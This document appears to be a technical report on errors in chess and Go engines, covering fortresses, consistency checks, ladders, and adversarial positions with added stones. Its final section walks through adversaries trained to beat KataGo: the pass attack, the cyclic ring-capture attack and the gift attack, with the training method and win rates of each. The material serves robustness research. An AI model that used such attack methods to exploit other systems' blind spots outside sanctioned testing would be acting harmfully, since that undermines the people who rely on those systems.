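A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if both players make 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The bishops can occupy the 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways, so Black can easily avoid repeating a position. The search then reaches a forced draw only after 100 half-moves, twice the depth of 50 that Stockfish can reach. In Plaskett's puzzle, which *Chess AI* used to test Stockfish, more depth eventually corrected the score because the position contained a forced checkmate, which a fortress does not.

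### Harmless and costly errors

A misjudgement harms the engine's result only if it leads the engine to play a move that turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss.

Misjudging the Penrose position can lose the game for White but does Black no harm. Black can't force a win, so an engine playing Black loses nothing by scoring the position as won. White has seven legal moves, of which four king moves draw and the other three lose. An engine playing White that scores all seven as lost may choose a losing rook capture because it reduces Black's lead.

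ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* describes a 1979 game in which an engine's misjudgment did no harm. The program CHESS 4.8 had a pawn one step from promotion against the queen of David Levy, an International Master. It scored its position as completely lost but defended perfectly and drew. The article also gives a composed position that engines lose by choosing the wrong move. White is far behind in material and can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and then advancing five pawns to lock the board.

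An engine can also turn a winning position into a draw by trading into a fortress. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) analyses a position from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai. White has a king on a2, a queen on b2 and a knight on a4. Black has a bishop on g3 and has just moved the queen to b6, where the knight can take it.

All the leading programs of the time took the queen, as Petrosian had. Black recaptures with a pawn and then closes the kingside by giving up another pawn. White's queen can't get past the locked pawns, so its advantage over Black's bishop is useless. The engine Rybka scored the fortress between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favor at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves.

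White could have won by leaving the black queen alone and moving the king to a4 and the knight to b3 to win the pawn on a5. This plan takes seven white moves before the capture. Even a search that reached the capture would find a gain of only one pawn, which looks small compared with winning a queen for a knight.

Taking the queen meets part of this report's definition of exploiting the evaluator, because the program chooses the move based on an overestimate of its value. Extra search failed to correct Rybka's overestimate of the fortress but did not increase it.

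### Scores that stop rising with depth

Guid and Bratko detected fortresses by looking for scores that barely change as the search deepens. In a won position, a deeper search normally finds further progress, so the score rises. In a fortress, the score stays almost constant beyond a certain depth, and several moves usually get nearly the same score because none of them makes progress.

They tested the idea on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual, using Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini, at depths of 2 to 20 half-moves. In all 12 positions, both engines' scores levelled off, although Houdini's varied slightly.

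The test included only known fortresses, so it doesn't show how often the method would mistake a winnable position for a fortress. This can happen in one of Guid and Bratko's examples, where the position looks like a fortress and the scores of the highest-ranked moves stay flat, but White can win by sacrificing two pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30. When the researchers made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice became its first choice at a depth of 17.

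They therefore suggest examining all the moves when the scores stop rising and looking for one whose score keeps improving. This takes much more time per half-move of depth, but it can reveal a winning plan that the engine's normal search leaves out.

Flat scores can also prevent a program from winning an easy ending. Rybka 2.1c, an earlier version, gave every won position with king and rook against king a score of 4.92 if it searched at least four half-moves. When it searched ten half-moves, it failed to win 19 of 100 games from positions where it could force mate in 16 moves, but it won every game when it searched only two.

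More search therefore made Rybka worse at this ending. The positions it led to really were won, not overrated, but the deeper search didn't identify which of them were closer to mate. Later versions didn't have this fault.

### Neural engines on fortresses and Penrose positions

A network can learn to recognise fortresses if its training games contain enough of them. In 2021, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on variations made by adding or removing pieces. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) reports that even the best network did not solve them all with a million simulations per position. Often the search had explored the correct move too little, and Steingrimsson found that more exploration helped. In other cases Leela misjudged the position but still chose the correct move, so the error was harmless.

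Zahavy and colleagues then tested AlphaZero on 15 difficult multi-step puzzles, which they called the Challenge set, and on 53 fortresses and Penrose positions. They retrained AlphaZero in several ways and gave each version a million simulations per position. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above:

| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
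| Some games start from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Some also start from later positions in the solutions | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| More random choice of moves | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Altered count towards the fifty-move rule | 94.1% | 100% |

AlphaZero learned from the results of games it played from the puzzle positions, without being given the solutions. This suggests that it had failed earlier because it lacked experience, rather than because its network couldn't represent a fortress.

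This learning carried over better when the positions were more similar. When AlphaZero trained on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88 percent of the rest. When it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on another, it solved 12 percent. So training on known fortresses may leave unfamiliar ones unsolved.

Search helped in some of these positions and not in others. In one Penrose position, the ordinary network scored White's moves as winning, and search corrected the scores to a draw. In the original Penrose position, the network again predicted a win, but search changed this to a loss, even though four of White's moves draw.

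Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of AlphaZero players. The players shared one network, with an extra input that selected the player. All but one were rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. Each player searched a puzzle separately, and a rule based on their search results determined whose move to use.

With five players and a million simulations, the team solved 11.1 percentage points more of 200 hard puzzles from a computer-chess forum than its main player did alone, but only 2.9 points more of the Penrose set. With ten players, longer training and 100 million simulations, it gained 9.2 points on the forum puzzles and did 0.6 points worse on the Penrose set, a difference within the margin of error. Even if someone who knew the answers had chosen the player for each puzzle, the larger team would have gained only about 4 points on the Penrose set.

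The team did better in ordinary play, where it rated 50 Elo points above AlphaZero, while its main player alone rated 30 points above. Different players help most when at least one of them avoids the error, but on the Penrose positions they seem to have mostly made the same error.

### Anti-computer play

Human players once used locked positions to beat chess engines that calculated better than they did. They blocked the pawns, avoided exchanges and manoeuvred slowly towards an advantage too far ahead for the engine's search to reach. World champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against the program Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing conservatively for such an advantage, although the match ended 4–4.

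In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he closed the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka played too aggressively for a win and lost. A wrong score can make an engine lose a game it could have drawn. If the engine scores its position as far better than its opponent's, it avoids a draw by the fifty-move rule, so it eventually has to capture or move a pawn, even if that weakens its position. Nakamura later drew with a bot called Mittens in a similar way.

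Such results have become rare, and recent evidence suggests that people can no longer rely on these tactics. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that Nakamura, by then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of Leela in online blitz, although Leela started each game without a knight. The developers had tuned this version for games at these odds, and the match didn't test locked positions specifically. But a player who loses this heavily with an extra knight is unlikely to outmanoeuvre a full-strength engine regularly.

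Engines can still misjudge fortresses built by other engines. In an April 2025 game described by McShane, Stockfish scored its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress. After more than 30 moves without progress, Stockfish sacrificed a rook to break in, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. McShane doesn't say whether Stockfish had missed a win earlier, so the misjudgement may not have affected the result. Stockfish later won the match.

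*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a similar game in which Leela, using one of the paper's networks, reached a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish scored the fortress at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a winning chance of over 99 percent. Without search, the paper's largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and estimated a 76 percent chance of a draw. In this position, a better evaluator helped more than searching billions of extra positions.

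In their other example, Stockfish's misjudgment clearly led to a loss against Leela. Leela trapped a white rook on b3 behind its own pawns, and Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, even though it was searching hundreds of millions of positions. The rook was still on the board, so counting material gave little sign of the problem.

In January 2026, the Stockfish developers announced that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They credit correction history and other search refinements. The announcement gives no separate results for fortresses, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

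### Consistency tests

Outside solved endings, nobody can check most engine scores directly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) instead compares scores that should agree. If an engine gives very different scores to two equivalent positions, at least one score must be wrong.

They ran four checks on Leela with 400 visits per position:

- **Rotation and reflection:** without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change the result.
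- **Recommended move:** the score should stay about the same after the engine's own best move.
- **Forced move:** the score should stay the same after a player makes the only legal move.
- **Swapped sides:** exchanging White's and Black's positions, along with the turn to move, should give the same score for the player to move.

The rotation check used 200,000 randomly generated positions, and the other checks used 400,000 positions from a game database. The table gives the share of cases in which Leela's scores differed by more than each amount, on a scale from −1 to +1.

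| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, and the rotation check probably overstates their frequency in real play because master games seldom reach positions without pawns. But some errors were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chance at 68 percent. After the move, White could force mate, and Leela's estimate fell to zero.

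Searching with eight times as many visits made Leela more consistent, cutting the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions and keeps those that produce the largest disagreements. With 1,600 visits, it raised the share of rotation failures above 0.5 from 0.05 percent to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. Random tests therefore understate how often an engine fails when someone is looking for its errors.

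Stockfish also failed all four checks, but later work suggests that deeper search removes many of its inconsistencies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Méndez and colleagues that found deviations in every relation it tested on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced the deviations at the original depth of ten half-moves, but found that Stockfish was much more consistent when given deeper searches and positions from real games. For each position, they report a depth beyond which the deviations disappear.

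Consistent scores can still be wrong. If an engine scores both a fortress and its mirror image at +7, it passes a consistency check, although both positions are draws.

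## Go positions that value networks misjudge

Go programs misjudge some positions that human beginners get right. In many of the known cases, the result depends on a long forced sequence or an exact count, so one stone on the far side of the board can reverse the result.

### Ladders

A ladder is often the first tactic a Go player learns. The attacker keeps reducing the defender's group to a single liberty, and the defender can escape only by extending there. In the following example, letters name the columns from left to right (skipping I) and numbers name the rows from bottom to top. White has a stone on D4, and Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3.

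1. Black plays D5, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, at E4.
2. White extends to E4 and now has two liberties, E5 and F4.
3. Black plays F4, which leaves only E5.
4. White extends to E5 and again has two liberties, E6 and F5.
5. Black plays E6, which leaves only F5.
6. White extends to F5.

The pattern after move 6 is the same as after move 2, but one point further up and to the right. It repeats every four moves until White reaches the edge. On an otherwise empty board, Black captures the whole chain on move 59. If White already has a stone on Q16, the ladder runs into it and White escapes. Black usually loses the game after that, because the stones along the ladder's path are scattered and have many weaknesses, so Black has to know the outcome before move 1.

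A human player reads a ladder by tracing its diagonal across the board and checking what is on it. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a paper on Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero, includes a test with 100 ladder positions. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, the program still made mistakes on them late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped, but some mistakes remained.

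Although a ladder has almost no branches, it can be hard to search because the search has to follow it to the end, and the policy network determines how many visits get that far. If the policy gives each forced move a probability of 0.9 and the visits follow these probabilities, about eight of 1,600 visits reach the fiftieth move. With a probability of 0.8, only about one visit in 70,000 does. Until visits reach the end of the ladder, the search relies on the value network to predict the outcome.

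### Why local patterns are not enough

Most Go networks are convolutional. Each layer computes new numbers for every point from the previous numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information usually travels one point per layer. The largest network in Wu's paper on KataGo has about 40 such layers, enough for information to cross the board. But the layers must also follow the ladder step by step, for any starting point and any length. Facebook AI (2019) suggests that the network probably learns ladders by brute force, learning each extra length separately.

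In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a ladder's outcome can be predicted from a network's internal numbers. They trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that also had Transformer blocks, which let each point on the board use information from any other point directly. After training, they froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the defender escapes. On 166,500 new ladders, the predictions were correct 59 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 80 percent for the mixed one. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so guessing would not have scored 50 percent.

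*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) similarly found that, of the four board patterns tested, ladders were the hardest to detect from the networks' internal activations.

KataGo avoids the problem with a handwritten routine that works out ladders and gives the network the results as inputs. Of the 18 inputs for each point, three mark stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago, and a fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Wang and colleagues describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, but point out that this approach works only for weaknesses that developers know about and can program a solution for.

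When Wu removed KataGo's Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu didn't remove the ladder inputs separately in this test.

### Capturing races and liberty counts

Judging a capturing race requires an exact count of liberties. Suppose a black group with seven liberties is racing a white group with eight, with Black to move. The groups have no eyes and share no liberties, so each move fills one enemy liberty. After Black's seventh move, White has one liberty left, but White's seventh move fills Black's last liberty and captures the group. If Black had eight liberties, Black would capture first. In a race this simple, the player to move wins if they have at least as many liberties as the opponent.

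Adding up the empty points next to each stone can overcount a chain's liberties, because one point may touch several stones. For example, if a chain has stones on D4, E4 and E5, with nothing else nearby, the stones have three, two and three empty neighbours, which adds up to eight. But D5 touches both D4 and E5, so the chain has only seven liberties. To count the liberties of a 40-stone chain, a network has to combine information from across the board without counting any point twice.

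KataGo's inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties. The network has to compute larger counts itself. Some of its layers average numbers over the whole board and pass the result to every point, but that average doesn't directly give the liberty count of a particular group.

According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs occasionally miss that a group can be captured on the next move. The known examples involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate human player would judge correctly. They include the ring-shaped groups that the adversaries trained against KataGo attack.

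Search can resolve a race by playing it out, but a 14-move line is deep when both players could postpone it. If the search explores moves elsewhere instead, it evaluates thousands of positions that contain the same unresolved race, and averaging their values doesn't help if the network misjudges the race in all of them.

Small differences in value also lead to errors. In the endgame puzzles of Husna and Müller, KataGo made mistakes even in some simple positions, especially those with several long corridors of similar value. It often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less. In 125 positions where one type of move gained the most locally, KataGo's strong network with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6 percent of the time, but the most valuable move only 85 percent of the time. Self-play does little to teach the network this difference, because a less valuable move is just as good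 when it still wins.

### Openings repaired with chosen positions

The Flying Dagger is a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Some of its variations are extremely complicated and require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. A program whose policy gives such a move a tiny prior may not examine it in time. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's developers fixed this by adding a large collection of variations to the training. Other programs still played some variations badly in 2023.

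KataGo's training on the single hard problem mentioned earlier also used chosen positions. Jane Street reports that about 70 percent of the games began from that problem and the rest were ordinary, partly to keep KataGo good at normal play. The developers weren't sure at first that KataGo could learn the problem, which combined two known weaknesses, large fights and unusual shapes.

On very small boards, a systematic search can find some errors without a person pointing them out. The notes to KataGo's 7×7 opening book mention a variation that KataGo misjudges in normal analysis. The algorithm that expands the book found and corrected this error and several others.

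### A won position that KataGo often loses

Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that is easy for people but hard for KataGo. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them all, which surrounds a large white group on the right. Each gap between neighbouring columns has two empty points, and a black stone on either one connects the columns. Black therefore only has to play the other point when White plays in a gap, and otherwise connect any two columns.

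When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan is difficult because it is long and one missed reply is enough to lose. For example, a program that answers each of ten threats correctly 95 percent of the time answers all ten correctly in only about 60 percent of games.

KataGo also played White in these games and may have missed chances to punish Black, so a perfect opponent could have won more often. The position is very different from anything in a normal game. Wang and colleagues give only one figure, so it is unclear whether a longer search would help.

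### Adding stones that don't matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for misjudged positions much closer to normal play. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that did not change the result.

In one position from an AlphaGo Zero game, KataGo correctly plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. After researchers added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations played E11 instead. Amateur players can see that this is a mistake, because E11 saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1.

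To test many such positions automatically, the researchers needed a judge. They used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations per move and called it the examiner. An added stone counted as meaningless if it met two conditions:

- **It changes little.** Adding the stone changes the examiner's estimated winning chance by at most 0.1, so it is worth about as much as a pass.
- **It is in settled territory.** KataGo's network predicts with high confidence which player will own that point.

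In the one-stone version, a pass keeps the turn with the same player. In the two-stone version, each side gets one extra stone, and both stones together must also leave the winning chance within 0.1 of the original.

The examiner can make the same mistake as the program it is judging, since it may even use the same network. The researchers therefore gave it a hint by making it also evaluate the position after the best move from the original board:

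value of the new position = max( V(new position), 1 − V(new position after the original best move) )

*V* is the examiner's estimate of the winning chance for the player to move, and we subtract it from 1 because the turn has passed to the opponent. Suppose the examiner misses the killing move and rates the new position at 0.30. When it evaluates the position after that move, it estimates the opponent's winning chance at 0.08, so the value of the new position becomes 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

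Lan and colleagues tested for two kinds of error:

- **Value attack:** the program's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board but at least 0.5 away from it after the stones are added.
- **Policy attack:** the program's move on the original board costs at most 0.15 in winning chance, but its move on the new board costs at least 0.5. The original move must still be good on the new board, and the new move must also be bad on the original one.

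The last condition makes the mistake easier for a person to check, because the better move is known.

An attack on a game succeeded if any position in the game met these criteria. A success rate of 100 percent therefore means that every game contained at least one failure. Because each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, that rate doesn't show that the program usually fails when someone adds two stones.

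Without search, all four programs tested were vulnerable. Two-stone policy attacks succeeded in 92 percent of games against KataGo and in 96 or 97 percent against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Games between players of very unequal strength were harder to attack, possibly because the winner was too obvious to misjudge.

### What more search changed

The researchers then attacked KataGo at different numbers of search simulations, using 19 AlphaGo Zero games. They tried two stones only if one had failed, so the two-stone figures include the one-stone successes. With one simulation, KataGo uses its network alone.

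| Simulations per move | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two stones | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

The paper's abstract says that KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move in 58 percent of games, but in the results, 58 percent is the rate for value attacks and 68 percent is the rate for losing moves.

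KataGo resisted one-stone policy attacks much better with 50 simulations than the network did alone, but it did worse with five. The attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time against the network alone and 100 percent of the time with five simulations. That is a difference of only three games, but the number of altered positions the researchers tested also supports it. They tested an average of about 18,000 per game against the network alone, about 3,300 with five simulations, and about 90,000 with 50.

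A small search can make play worse because it adds the value network's errors to the policy's. Suppose the policy gives the killing move a prior of 0.50 and a bad move 0.30, with the rest spread over many other moves. The policy alone would play the killing move. But the value network wrongly rates the position after the killing move at 0.20 and the position after the bad move at 0.60. With five simulations, the first evaluates the current position and the second visits the killing move. Under PUCT with c = 1 and untried moves starting at 0.40, the remaining three visit the bad move, so the program plays it. A longer search would return to the killing move and might reach positions where the white stones have already been captured.

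The experiment doesn't quite show a search exploiting its own evaluator. The researchers looked for new positions at each simulation budget, so they didn't measure whether results on the same position got worse with five simulations. They also stopped at 50 simulations, far fewer than the thousands used in a serious match.

### Human checks

The examiner is itself a version of KataGo, so its evaluations aren't proof. Lan and colleagues also showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu (a solid club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), to check them. The players quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 percent of the examples, and reached the same conclusion about the rest after longer thought and discussion.

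The players could confirm that all of the new moves were mistakes when the program had played without search, but only 70 percent when it had searched. Lan and colleagues explain that search avoids the obvious blunders, so the remaining ones are subtler. The success rates with search therefore depend more on trusting the examiner.

An exact solver could remove some of this doubt. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that prove whether a group lives and identify the zone of the board that matters for the proof. The losing side's moves outside this zone provably can't affect the winner's strategy in that fight, though they may matter to the rest of the game.

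### Could such positions arise in a game?

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's inputs include the last five moves, and in a two-stone attack those moves include one that KataGo has just wasted. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular stone could also win much more easily, for example by making it resign.

Lan and colleagues partly support the objection with their finding that policy attacks often work because the network relies too heavily on the last move. In the example with E1, the network finds the right move even without search if the inputs list a white stone on E3 as the last move. The last move usually matters in normal games, so a network trained on them may learn to respond near it or to the threat it seems to make.

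As a simple remedy, the researchers gave the network the same stones with earlier moves listed as the most recent, and averaged the resulting move probabilities with the usual ones. Without any search, this cut the success rate of one-stone policy attacks from 84 to 58 percent and of two-stone attacks from 100 to 89 percent. By this measure, it protected KataGo better than a search of 25 simulations. The test may understate how much move order matters, because the misleading order still contributed half of each average.

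These tests used networks from 2022 or earlier. KataGo has kept training since, and its training site announced a new large network in April 2026. The same kind of error appeared in NoGo, a game in which captures are illegal. In 10 of 20 games, an AlphaZero-type network made at least one mistake that a much weaker program could identify, although that program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network.

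Lan and colleagues could construct such positions but acknowledged that they had no systematic way to lead a program into them during a game. They suggested training an agent against one particular program to do this.

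## Opponents trained to beat KataGo, and the attempts to stop them

Wang and colleagues trained agents to beat KataGo. The agents start from an empty board and can only place stones or pass, so they have to reach a position KataGo misjudges through ordinary play, while KataGo answers every move.

### Training an adversary

The researchers let the adversary run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but gave it no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

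The adversary's search chooses the adversary's own moves with PUCT, using its own network's priors and values, but samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. Suppose only one reply saves a KataGo group, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 0.02. A normal search that found the reply would try it more and more often, until the attack looked bad. The adversary's search tries it on only about 2 percent of its visits to that position, so the attack keeps its high value.

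This forecast leaves out KataGo's search. The adversary can simulate that search too, but simulating 100 visits makes its own search take roughly 100 times as much computation, so the researchers mostly used the forecast without it. Against KataGo with a million visits per move, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When it simulated a KataGo search of between 10 and 100,000 visits, depending on the position, it found the right move in all five.

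The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers used a curriculum. The final adversary went through 28 stages, starting against a weak early KataGo network without search. It then faced stronger networks, and finally the strongest one with more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary moved up a stage when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

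The adversary's network is small, and evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs. Training it still took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), mainly because KataGo's searches were so large in the last stages. That is 14 percent of the computation the researchers estimate went into training KataGo, and a version trained with 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

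### The pass attack

The first successful adversary relied on the scoring rules. Under the rules in these games, which KataGo had also trained on, dead stones stay on the board for scoring unless they have been captured. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. Human players would have called the scattered stones dead. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. KataGo's large area earned few points because it still contained enemy stones.

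Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games against the adversary. After its last stone in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo searched with only eight visits, and the attack stopped working at 32 visits.

The researchers also blocked the attack with a handwritten rule that let KataGo pass only when it had nowhere left to play except its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But another adversary learned to exploit the rule by setting up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, since a program that can't pass may have to move first.

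### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It won by capturing large ring-shaped groups, and just as reliably when they removed the rule. In a typical game, with KataGo as Black using 1,600 visits per move, the attack went as follows.

1. From move 20, White builds a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and Black is already far ahead.
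2. Black's stones surround this group and connect with each other, which closes the ring.
3. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Black is strong in this area and leaves many of White's moves unanswered.
4. Black now has to rescue the ring, for example by capturing the white group inside it or by connecting the ring to a safe group. Black plays elsewhere.
5. With move 189, White closes the last way out. White later captures the ring and wins by a wide margin.

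While White's stones remain inside Black's ring, the ring doesn't have the two eyes that would make it safe. Black can easily win the capturing race, because White's inner group has few liberties, and had more than 50 turns after move 74 to do so. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found this way to save the ring.

KataGo typically puts its winning chance above 99 percent for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

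### People and other programs

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat any opponent. KataGo and Leela Zero both lost to Pelrine even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo and two other programs in the same way.

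The adversary itself did worse when it faced programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies in these games. Even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Outside this one strategy, the adversary is weak. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public copy that played over 2,300 games on KGS reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The adversary also did poorly against a very early KataGo network. The researchers suggest that this network often made unnecessary defensive captures, some of which happened to save the group under attack.

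### Why a ring might confuse the network

David Wu hypothesizes that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Information spreads from stone to stone through the network's layers, and in a ring it can return to where it started. If the network doesn't track which stones' liberties it has already counted, it counts them again.

Suppose a ring of stones has five liberties left. A procedure that moves along the stones and adds up the liberties it passes would reach 10 after two laps and 15 after three. On a chain with two ends, it would stop at the far end and give the right total. A group with 15 liberties needs no immediate defense, so this miscount would explain why KataGo keeps playing elsewhere.

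Wang and colleagues found that the closed shape matters. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without affecting which groups were alive or what the best move was. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. The clearest difference inside the network was in two or three of the 256 sets of numbers that layer 26 computes for the board. The same sets differed between the ordinary network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. These results connect the error to rings but don't show that the network is counting anything.

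### How search affects the attack

The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, an observed rate of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 58 and 84 percent. The drop from 82 to 72 percent could be due to chance, but both rates are clearly lower than the 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, which is too slow for normal play.

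The win rates alone don't show that search corrected KataGo's judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if it didn't search, so the predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A KataGo that searches more might also form fewer rings of stones for unrelated reasons.

To separate these effects, the researchers took ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Pelrine found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and KataGo then searched that position again with more visits. An inconclusive move is one that only postpones the decision, such as a threat that White has to answer.

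| Visits | Correct move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The final adversary, which had trained against much deeper searches, set traps that were harder to see. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 of the earlier adversary's wins against a smaller search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

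Eight moves is not deep for a search of that size, so something must be keeping it from reaching the capture. The policy network is one possible cause. Suppose it gives each of White's four moves a probability of 0.01 because the ring looks safe. If the visits followed these priors, only about ten out of a billion would reach the capture. The rest would end in positions where the ring is still on the board and the network still evaluates it as safe, so averaging them wouldn't correct the error.

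### Does KataGo's search lead it into the trap?

KataGo's search could contribute to these losses in two ways. It could steer the game towards a ring because the network overrates positions with rings, or the ring could form for other reasons and the search could fail to detect the danger. The search would be exploiting its own evaluator only in the first case.

The games suggest that the main problem is a failure to notice. Forming a ring isn't necessarily a mistake. In one of Pelrine's wins, completing the ring was the best move at the time, and in the game described above KataGo could have saved its group for more than 100 moves afterwards. KataGo was also winning easily before the attack began, with an estimate above 90 percent by move 10. When nearly every sensible move looks like a win, an overrated ring can't look much better than the alternatives. (A very large search can still decide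 between moves on a tiny difference in value, so this doesn't rule out steering.)

KataGo also formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all ten of the games the researchers examined in which it beat the adversary. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring, either at once or a turn later, but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke out, often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

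The losing move comes closer to exploitation, because KataGo plays elsewhere when it overrates the position that follows. But if its search were exploiting that error, more visits should have made the choice worse, and in the ten positions more visits mostly made it better. However, KataGo had got all ten positions wrong with 1,600 visits, so they couldn't include any where a larger search replaced a correct move with a losing one.

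Wang and colleagues didn't test for steering directly. A test could start from positions just before a ring forms, vary KataGo's visits, and record how often it completes the ring and how highly it rates doing so. If the search is steering, KataGo should complete the ring more often and rate it more highly as visits increase, while its results get worse.

### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Wu chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 percent of 2,000 games against the new network without search and none of 400 against it with search.

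Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against these newer networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network playing with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the example game it built the ring at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo's network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

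They also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found a different strategy, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games against KataGo with 512 visits, even though KataGo's inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

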